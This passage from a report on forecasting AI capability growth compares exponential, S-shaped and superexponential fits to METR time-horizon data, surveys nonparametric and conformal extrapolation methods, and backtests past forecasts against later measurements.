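In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which agrees with METR's 109 days. The faster pace is therefore not just chance variation over a few months. However, according to *METR Time Horizons*, METR based its original suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 on only six data points.

Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration around the release of the first reasoning systems in 2024. Developers train these systems to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that its evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

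Another weakness of the long-run figure is that METR did not re-estimate the systems from before 2023 when it enlarged its task suite, so it cannot compare the growth rates measured with the old and new suites over the whole period. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Recent breaks are the hardest to measure. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview system in April 2026, it estimated how much faster its capability index had grown since an earlier release. With the break placed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the break placed at Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold. The larger figure depends mostly on the jump between two systems. An analyst who tries several break dates and reports the most striking one will also find false breaks,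 unless the significance test accounts for having searched across dates.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The same lack of information affects S-shaped curves. Suppose that the horizon h follows a logistic curve with ceiling K:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, this is almost exactly the exponential curve E = K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves E unchanged, so we cannot tell from early data whether the ceiling is low or high.

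The S-curve's horizon h is related to the exponential's horizon E and the ceiling K by h = E/(1 + E/K). The S-curve is only 1% below the exponential when E is 1% of the ceiling, and 9% below when E is 10% of it. At the inflection point t₀, where growth in hours per year peaks, the horizon is half the ceiling and the S-curve is still only one doubling below the exponential. That gap is not much larger than the scatter of 0.8 doublings in the thirty-system example, so a forecaster is unlikely to find clear evidence of a ceiling much before the horizon reaches half of it.

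Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the trend had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025, and dated the inflection to 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the logistic curve typically missed by about five minutes and the exponential by about 18.

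This comparison favors the S-curve for two reasons. Ge and colleagues chose it to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself, so systems with horizons of seconds or a few minutes had almost no influence on the fit. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a twofold error counts equally at every length. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the comparison used the same points as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not rigorous, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own.

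Later measurements contradict this S-curve. METR had estimated the time horizon of the leading systems of mid-2025 at roughly two hours, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of roughly four. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The lower end of Cotra's interval and the lowest of Barry's adjusted estimates are both above five hours, so the true horizon could be within the ceiling only if measurement error were larger than either allows.

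Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the result for Claude Opus 4.6 does not favor either one. By the time the two forecasts diverged, the best systems were too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of a plateau, but an average over a long period could hide a recent slowdown.

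The argument behind this model is more useful than its dates. Ge and colleagues proved that if capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, it can keep growing fast until the last technology matures. Each technology contributes exponential growth while it is young, and the overall growth rate falls by that technology's share as it matures. On a logarithmic chart, this product can only bend downwards, so the theorem cannot explain why growth sped up in 2024. Their fitted model accounts for the speed-up by adding reasoning as a new technology partway through. Its forecast therefore depends on whether another new technology will arrive, which they say cannot be determined from the data.

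### Judging a trend by its age

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that even if every exponential must end, there is no particular reason for it to end when an analyst is looking. For example, the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would stabilize, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would stall. These examples are persuasive but selective. The same post describes a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour.

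For a trend whose causes are unknown, the post recommends Lindy's law, under which a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. The calculation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old, the probability that it lasts at least s more years is then

a / (a + s)

Counted from 2019, the trend is seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. The median remaining life is seven years.

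The formula assumes a Pareto distribution, which gives very long lives a substantial probability, and Astral Codex Ten admits to not knowing what that assumption means for AI. The result also depends on the start date, which by the post's own rule is the trend's last change of shape. If that was the shift to faster growth in 2024, the trend was about two and a half years old by mid-2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 44%. The formula also doesn't predict whether the change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

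The argument is therefore more useful for challenging confident claims that a plateau is imminent than for estimating probabilities. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar distinction and says that anyone who predicts a plateau should explain the mechanism or justify departing from the default.

### Doublings that get easier or harder

The AI Futures Project sets the shape of the trend with a single parameter, here called d. Each doubling of the time horizon is d times as difficult as the one before. If research progresses steadily, growth is exponential when d is 1, superexponential when d is below 1, and slower than exponential when d is above 1. The group measures difficulty by the amount of AI progress a doubling requires, so its model can calculate separately how much AI speeds up research.

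Leaving that speed-up aside, suppose that the next doubling takes τ months. The time needed for n doublings is

τ·(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or simply n·τ when d is 1. Going from 12 hours to 125 working years, which is 250,000 hours, takes about 14.3 doublings. The dates below assume that the count starts in February 2026 and that the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| d | Horizon reaches 125 years | Horizon becomes infinite |
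|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | March 2032 | Never |
| 1.00 | May 2030 | Never |
| 0.95 | March 2029 | February 2032 |
| 0.92 | September 2028 | November 2029 |

Raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays the predicted arrival of the 125-year horizon by 20 months, even with the same starting point and current pace. The historical data are compatible with both values. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 months as part of a gradual acceleration, d is roughly 0.92. If it fell in a single break in 2024, d could have been exactly 1 both before and after the break.

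When d is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, τ/(1 − d), after which the horizon is infinite. The physicist and blogger titotal raised this as one of the main objections in a June 2025 critique of the forecast behind AI 2027. In the superexponential version of that earlier forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the total can never exceed ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon. Starting a thousand times lower adds ten doublings but barely changes the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. To titotal, this insensitivity suggested that the short timelines came from the assumed curve, not the data.

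Titotal also argued that the curve matched past progress poorly when run backwards, that the forecasters had offered little evidence for choosing it, and that a graph they had published did not show the trajectory their model produced. More generally, titotal objected to people basing major decisions on such a weakly supported model.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the work. He defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds. An AI system that could do anything a person can do, however long it takes, would have an unlimited time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards before AI reaches that point, if it ever does. Each doubling of the time horizon may also require fewer new skills as tasks get longer, so that going from one month to two is easier than going from one hour to two. The forecasters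 defended the use of weak models by arguing that people have to plan around some expectation anyway, and that an explicit model is easier to criticize than an intuition.

The argument from unlimited horizons is a good reason to expect the trend to bend eventually, but it does not show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be. Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date and found that METR's data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date. Any such date in a forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the forecaster's assumptions. The AI Futures Project's later model is better in this respect because it uses a range of parameter values and lets readers change them.

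### When AI changes the pace of AI research

Another source of acceleration is the use of AI systems to do AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace. METR based this finding on eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews with employees, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

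The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval excludes the low end of that range, where growth has barely changed, because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which statistical model to use.

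Including systems from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' systems.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR had full access to the evidence, but says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

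The finding surprised forecasters who already expected rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of at least that large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They considered several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusions.

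They then used several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertain parameters. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These dates span more than a year, although the methods use much of the same recent evidence.

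### What theory and outside evidence can add

If the data cannot settle the shape, a forecaster can look for a reason to expect one. A simple growth model shows what that reason would have to establish. Let S be the quality of AI software, and suppose that the growth rate of S is proportional to

S^(p − q)

The exponent p measures how much better software increases useful research effort, and q measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. If computing power is fixed, growth is superexponential when p is greater than q, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when p is smaller.

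In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. A twofold speed-up from extra labor shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments was not already preventing gains of that size, though it could still become decisive later. In the simple model, the findings suggest that p is larger than Davidson had thought, but they don't show that it exceeds q.

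*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses theory to check whether METR's estimate is plausible. Capability improves with more training compute and better software. If software normally provides half of all progress, doubling the overall pace without compute growing any faster requires software to improve three times as fast. If software provides two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

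She then assumes that researchers' labor and experimental computing power matter about equally, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labor. This gives a range of roughly four to nine. Because ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, she raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's employees report a gain of about twelve. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on several rough assumptions and informal self-reports.

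Theory can also give reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the fast growth since 2024 came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from whether their attempts succeed. Developers could raise spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it becomes a large part, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicted that slower progress would return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted period includes 2027.

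*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use in real work at their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would push back the forecast dates for such work by about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, and a curve fitted to benchmark results would have the wrong slope for real work as well as the wrong level. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish this, but a longer series of such data could help distinguish between the curves.

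## Letting the data choose the curve: nonparametric methods

A forecaster who cannot decide between a straight line, a quadratic and an S-curve can instead use a nonparametric method, which lets the data determine the curve's shape. Such methods still make assumptions, but weaker ones, such as smoothness, which limits how much the curve can change between nearby dates. With enough data, they can follow a bend or kink that nobody anticipated.

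Nonparametric methods still need an assumption about the future. Assuming that a curve is smooth is enough to estimate it within the range of the data, but estimating it outside that range requires a further assumption, as Pfister and Bühlmann explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024). Every nonparametric forecast relies on one, often a software default.

### Local regression and splines

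Local regression estimates the curve at each date by fitting a line to the nearby points, giving closer points more weight. A narrow neighborhood makes the curve follow the data closely, including the noise, while a very wide one makes it almost an ordinary straight line. Past the last point, all the neighbors are on one side, so the method extends a line fitted to the latest systems. In the thirty-system example, a line through the last two years missed the real curve by 1.3 doublings in year 9, with a confidence interval of ±4.1.

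Another option is a spline, the kind of joined-up curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's task data. A smoothing spline is the curve f that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term penalizes distance from the data, the second penalizes bending, and λ sets the balance between them. Past the last point there are no data to fit, so bending there would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The best curve is therefore straight outside the range of the data, however much it bends inside.

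Other methods extrapolate differently by default. An ordinary cubic spline continues its last cubic piece, which can rise or fall steeply, and methods built from decision trees continue at a constant level. In the example, the real curve is rising by 2.5 doublings a year when the data end at year 6. Even if every method recovered the curve perfectly up to that point, by year 9 a straight extension would be 0.75 doublings too low and a flat one 8.25 too low.

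### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, under which the curve's values at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies a prior mean m(x), which is the expected curve before seeing any data, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's values at two dates. The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

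k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation of the curve around its mean, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the curve's values at two dates falls as the dates move apart.

Let y be the list of measured values and m the list of prior means at the same dates. K is the matrix of covariances between those dates, k* is the list of covariances between them and a new date x*, σ² is the variance of the scatter and I is the identity matrix. The forecast for the curve at x* is then

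mean = m(x*) + k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

The mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the data's deviations from it, and the variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain. As with the straight line, a prediction interval requires adding σ² to this variance.

Both corrections depend on k*, which shrinks towards zero as x* moves away from the data. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021) describes the limit, where the data provide no information and the forecast returns to the prior mean with the prior's full width. The forecast approaches this limit quickly. With a length scale of two years, the curve's value four years past the last point has a correlation of exp(−2), or 0.14, with its value at that point. Even if measured perfectly, the last point alone would move the forecast by only 14% of that point's deviation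 from the prior mean and reduce the forecast's standard deviation by about 1%.

A whole series provides more information than its last point because it also reveals the slope. Suppose that the data in the thirty-system example had established the real level and slope at year 6 exactly, and nothing else. With a constant prior mean m, the forecast h years later is

m + exp(−h²/(2ℓ²))·(straight-line forecast − m)

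Measured in doublings since year 0, the real curve averages 5.5 over the data, reaches 12 at year 6 and would be 20.25 at year 9. Extending the slope at year 6 gives 19.5 at year 9. If m is 5.5 and ℓ is two years, the Gaussian process forecasts only 10.0 at year 9, so the time horizon would fall to about a quarter of its year 6 level. If s is 3.5, roughly the spread of the real curve over the data, the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 15.6, well below the real curve's 20.25.

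Keeping the same data and kernel but using the best-fitting straight line as the prior mean raises the forecast by eight doublings, to 18.1. That is still 2.1 doublings too low.

The kernel matters just as much. *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (2020) warns that the squared-exponential kernel does not extrapolate more than one length scale past the data, and *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013) calls Gaussian processes with this kernel "simply smoothing devices". A linear kernel does extrapolate, but it makes the method equivalent to Bayesian linear regression, which again assumes a straight line.

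Analysts can add kernels together to combine a trend, a seasonal cycle and smooth local deviations. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, used this approach on monthly background checks for handgun purchases in Vermont. They fitted seven years of data up to a Supreme Court ruling on gun ownership in June 2008, and forecast what would have happened without the ruling. With a linear trend, many of the later months fell outside the forecast's interval, which suggested that something had changed. With a quadratic trend, the interval was so wide that they could not rule out ordinary growth. They conclude that analysts have to choose between the two trends using information from outside the data.

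Their simulations look more encouraging. The Gaussian process's intervals for a treatment effect covered the true value at least about as often as they should, even where data were sparse, while a linear model's intervals did badly. But the simulated curves were sums of bell-shaped bumps, much like the curves that a squared-exponential kernel assumes, so they were an easier test than capability trends that keep rising.

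In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026) compared 16 forecasting methods on 97 real datasets, from energy use to sales. By average rank, the Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel came second to last, ahead only of a forecast that repeats the latest value. When they estimated the prior mean and covariances from earlier stretches of the same kind of data, the Gaussian process came fifth.

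### Limiting how sharply the curve can bend

Another approach is to state the assumption about the future directly. If the level and slope at the edge of the data are known, and the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) is never more than M in either direction, Taylor's theorem limits how far the curve can depart from a straight extension. At distance h, the error is at most

M·h²/2

In the example, the slope rises from 1.5 to 2.5 doublings a year over six years, so the curvature is 1/6. Setting M to 1/6 gives a limit of 0.75 doublings after three years and 3 after six. The range for year 9 is 18.75 to 20.25 doublings. The real curve is exactly at the top of that range because it bends upwards at the maximum rate throughout.

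The data can provide an estimate of past curvature, but not M for the future. Suppose the pace doubles during the year after the last data point, from 2.5 to 5 doublings a year, and then stays there. The curve reaches 25.75 in year 9, which is 5.5 doublings above the top of the range. Allowing for this would require an M of 2.5, fifteen times the past value. The range would then extend 11 doublings, or a factor of more than 2,000, in each direction, which is far too wide to be useful.

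Pfister and Bühlmann propose taking the limits from the data by assuming that a chosen derivative is never more extreme outside the data than inside. Applying this assumption to the slope keeps growth between 1.5 and 2.5 doublings a year and gives a range of 16.5 to 19.5 in year 9, which is below the real curve. Applying it to the curvature, which is constant in this example, shrinks the range to the single correct value. Choosing which derivative to limit is therefore much like choosing between a line and a quadratic.

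Their method does give a useful warning when its extrapolation is uncertain. They divide the width of the range by the typical scatter and advise caution when the ratio exceeds one. For the range based on slope, the ratio is 3.75. The quality of the fit doesn't provide such a warning. In one of their illustrations, a straight line had a typical error of 0.31 on data from a linear process and 0.30 on data from a curved one, but it extrapolated well only for the linear process.

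Noise in the data also makes the level and slope at the edge uncertain. In the example, the slope of a line fitted to the last ten systems has a standard error of about 0.44 doublings a year. After three years, that alone contributes a standard error of 1.3 doublings, more than the 0.75 allowed for curvature.

### Learning from many past curves

If many similar curves already exist, they can supply the missing assumption. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on 1.6 million synthetic scaling curves, each built from one to four segments, some of them rising, with added noise. The network received the first part of a curve and learned to assign high probability to the rest. Given a real curve, it produces an approximate Bayesian forecast in a single pass, with the distribution of synthetic curves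 as its prior.

They tested it on four groups of real curves. The table compares its typical error with those of three alternatives, including a Gaussian process whose kernel is a small neural network. The researchers excluded a few fits that failed.

| Method | Image classification (72 curves) | Language tasks (44) | Language-system training runs (192) | Double descent (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
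| Gaussian process, learned kernel | 21.8% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Power law with a floor | 8.6% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 12.1% |
| Broken neural scaling law | 4.1% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Prior-data fitted network | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

In double descent, the error falls, rises and then falls again, which a plain power law cannot reproduce. The pretrained network had the lowest error in all four groups, while the Gaussian process did worse than the power law in each. The network and the Gaussian process are both flexible, but only the network had a prior designed for scaling curves. Lee and colleagues also tried spline regression, which had a typical error of 73% on the image curves.

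The network's uncertainty estimates were the best calibrated of seven Bayesian methods in three of the four groups, but the stated probabilities still typically differed from actual frequencies by about 23 to 34 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also adjusted the curve generator by hand until its output resembled real curves from these domains, which may have improved their results.

The generator assumes that a curve falling where its visible part ends never has another break after that point. Lee and colleagues chose this because almost anything could happen after an unseen break, and allowing for one would have produced excessive uncertainty and poor forecasts. This is a sensible way to reduce average error, but the intervals therefore exclude the kind of surprise that a capability forecaster may worry about most.

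*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network on real accuracy curves instead of synthetic ones. The 9,504 curves come from 144 public training runs, each measured on 66 tasks. The runs cover six system sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion weights, and 24 training datasets. The network takes the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the probabilities that the partly trained system assigns to a large sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

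The baselines were logistic laws, broken scaling laws and an earlier network for extrapolating learning curves. The researchers gave both kinds of law an advantage by supplying the true future loss instead of making them predict it. On unfamiliar systems, the Pythia family and OLMo-Hybrid (which combines a transformer with recurrent layers), the laws' errors were still about four times as large as on familiar systems trained with a new random seed. The new network had the lowest error in every setting. It also did slightly better on 13 tasks excluded from its training than it did overall.

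This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility. The laws were fixed curves from loss to score, fitted to earlier runs, while the network could also use the new run's early scores. A version of the network without loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic laws, so the early scores probably helped a lot. The extrapolation was also short, covering only a factor of five from the first fifth of a run to its end.

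The network was well calibrated, with 77.6% of the outcomes falling within its 80% intervals, although an overall figure like this can hide lower coverage on unfamiliar architectures. Its average error was half a percentage point on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but more than five points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where a broken scaling law did slightly better.

Both methods assume that the new curve resembles the earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for another training run, because thousands of runs exist and developers often repeat similar recipes. It is much harder to justify for time horizons plotted against release date, because there is only one history of leading AI systems. A forecaster could train a network on the histories of other technologies, but the forecast would then depend largely on which technologies they judged to resemble AI.

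### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any forecasting method without assuming that the fitted curve is right. In its simplest form, the analyst sets aside some of the data for calibration and fits the curve to the rest. The analyst then measures how far each calibration point lies from the curve and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage with n calibration points, the half-width of the interval is the error at position 0.95·(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 points, that is the largest error. With fewer, the method cannot guarantee 95% coverage with a finite interval.

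The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 19 calibration points, each of the 20 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds all the others one time in twenty. The guarantee holds even if the fitted curve is badly misspecified, because a poor fit produces large calibration errors and therefore a wide interval.

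Systems released after the end of the data are not exchangeable with those released before. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 11 of the thirty systems in the example, chosen at random, and uses the other 19 to calibrate the interval. Its half-width is about two doublings, which is appropriate for another system from the same six years. The method gives the same width in year 9, where the real curve is 2.75 doublings above the best line, so the interval would contain the next system's horizon only about a quarter of the time. The guarantee fails for the same reason when an analyst extrapolates from small training runs to much larger ones.

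Statisticians have worked out how much coverage can fall when the data drift. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that, for independent observations, one version of the method has coverage of at least

1 − 2α − (2/n)·Σ d(Pᵢ, Pₙ₊₁)

where α is the nominal error rate and d is the total variation distance between the distribution of a past observation and that of the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they cannot overlap. With α at 0.05 and an average distance of 0.1, coverage is at least 70%. For a system released after all the others, the release date alone makes the distance 1 if the date is part of the observation. The limit is then below zero and guarantees nothing. Actual coverage could still be good, but the analyst would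 need some other reason to expect it.

Giving recent data more weight can reduce the problem. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is small if the drift is slow and the weights fall with age, or if plenty of data have arrived since the last sudden change. This helps little with a break that has just happened or is still to come. A forecaster also can't easily calculate the loss in advance, since *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating the total variation distance between two distributions is impractical without knowing their densities.

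Bryant and Liu use a form of conformal prediction, building intervals from a formula's errors on higher-compute runs. They set the upper and lower limits separately, so an interval can be lopsided if the formula usually misses in one direction. Calibrating on these runs matches the real task better than calibrating on random points. However, the coverage guarantee still requires the next jump in compute to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, and a longer jump usually isn't.

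### When a simple curve forecasts better

Flexible methods are most useful within the range of the data, where they can estimate a value between two measurements or show that a formula is wrong. If a smooth fit repeatedly departs from a straight line by more than the fit's own uncertainty, the analyst has good evidence that the line is misspecified and some idea of where it fails. They can then look for a better formula or a cause, such as a new training method.

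A flexible curve has to estimate more from the same data, which can add more error to an extrapolation than the flexibility removes. The expected squared error of an estimated curve is its squared bias plus its variance. In year 9 of the example, the straight line has a bias of 2.75 doublings and a standard error of 0.53, for a typical error of 2.8. The quadratic has no bias, because the real curve is quadratic, and its standard error is about 1.9, so it forecasts better than the line.

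If the bend were gentle enough, the straight line would forecast better than the quadratic. The two are equally accurate when the coefficient c of the t² term equals its own standard error, which is about 0.054 with thirty systems. At that value, the doubling time falls from 7.1 to 5.2 months over the six years, so a straight line is clearly the wrong form, yet it would forecast year 9 as accurately as the correct quadratic. With 120 systems over the same period, the standard error halves, so the quadratic forecasts better once c exceeds about 0.027.

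Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed their curve generator. Adding breaks and rising segments cut the network's error on double-descent curves from about 7% to 3%, but raised it from 1.5% to 1.9% on the language tasks, where the real curves were simpler. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods more broadly and also found that no single approach to uncertainty was best in every setting.

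A forecaster with a short, noisy series may therefore have good reason to extend a simple curve even if they doubt it is right. The lower variance improves the central forecast, but the curve's usual interval still does not account for bias from the curve having the wrong shape.

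## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Measuring how far similar forecasts have missed is one way to find out how much error a wrong curve causes. A backtest fits a method to the data available at some past date and scores its forecasts against what followed. With a rolling start date, the analyst fits the method to the data up to year 1, forecasts the later years and records the errors, then repeats this with the data up to year 2, and so on for every possible date. This produces a set of errors for each forecasting distance, such as one year ahead or three.

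The errors of past forecasts reflect everything that went wrong, including wrongly assumed curve shapes and changes in trend, which a straight line's interval leaves out. In the thirty-system example with the gentle bend, an analyst who fitted a line to the first three years and forecast year 6 would have been 1.6 doublings too low on average. That is a useful warning, but it understates the later error. The same method misses by 2.75 doublings when it forecasts year 9 from year 6, because the line then averages over a longer stretch of the bend.

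Six years of data also allow only one such test, and a single error can't establish how wide an interval should be. To get more errors, a forecaster has to use errors from other trends.

### Errors from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

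y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n_t is the random shock in year t, with standard deviation K. When a system scores above a straight-line trend, the trend still predicts that later systems will fall near the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. The analyst estimates the drift as the average of the last m annual changes, which depends only on the first and last values in that period.

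For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the variance of the sum of τ new shocks, each with variance K². The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has variance K²/m. This error adds up over τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ².

In the thirty-system example, the scatter of 0.8 doublings was temporary. Suppose instead that each year brings a permanent shock with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. If the analyst has six annual changes and forecasts three years ahead, the forecast variance is 0.64 × 4.5. The standard error is then 1.7 doublings and the 95% interval is ±3.3, compared with ±2.0 for the straight line.

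To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made a forecast from every feasible year, using only six years of costs each time, and compared 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead with the actual costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow another good year. When they added a parameter θ for this correlation, a value of 0.63 matched the observed errors at nearly every horizon.

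| Method, three years ahead | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| Straight line | ±2.0 doublings (factor of 3.9) |
| Random walk, K known | ±3.3 (10) |
| Random walk with correlated shocks, K known | ±4.1 (18) |
| The same, with K estimated from the six changes | about ±5.4 (43) |

Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ, 0.63, by fitting it to past forecast errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which the tests rejected. They think a model with one θ for every technology is likely misspecified, but it still described the errors well, probably because θ absorbed some of the effects of other things the model left out. Fitting to past errors is therefore attractive to a forecaster who doubts every available curve.

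The random walk would also have helped with the gentle bend. Its forecast starts from the actual level in year 6 and adds the average growth of two doublings a year. By year 9 it is 2.25 doublings too low, well inside the ±3.3 interval. But if the pace of growth doubled just after the last data point, the error would be about six doublings, outside even the widest interval in the table.

These intervals may be too narrow for AI, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the selection makes trends look more dependable than they were. Second, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The fitted relation between improvement rate and shock size implies annual shocks of about 1.5 doublings for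 a trend that rises by two doublings a year, nearly twice the 0.8 assumed here. The 1.5 estimate is also an extrapolation, because the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost only about 1.2 times a year.

### METR's extrapolation a year later

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months and extrapolated that they would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a central date of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. It warned that the calculation left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which together made up most of the researchers' uncertainty.

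It is too early to score those dates, but the growth rate they are based on can be checked. The table starts from METR's estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubles it every seven months, and compares the results with METR's later estimates.

| System | Seven-month trend | METR's original task suite | METR's enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
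| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 3 hours | no estimate | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

After a year, the measured horizon was about four times the extrapolated one. On the seven-month trend, AI systems would not have reached a 12-hour horizon until March 2027.

The change of task suite makes this comparison less clear than it looks. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both contain the trend's value on the original suite, but neither does on the enlarged one. METR's revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. This steepened the recent trend, shortening the doubling time for systems released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it accepted in order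 to have a better suite. It moved its tests to different software at the same time, but this had a relatively small effect.

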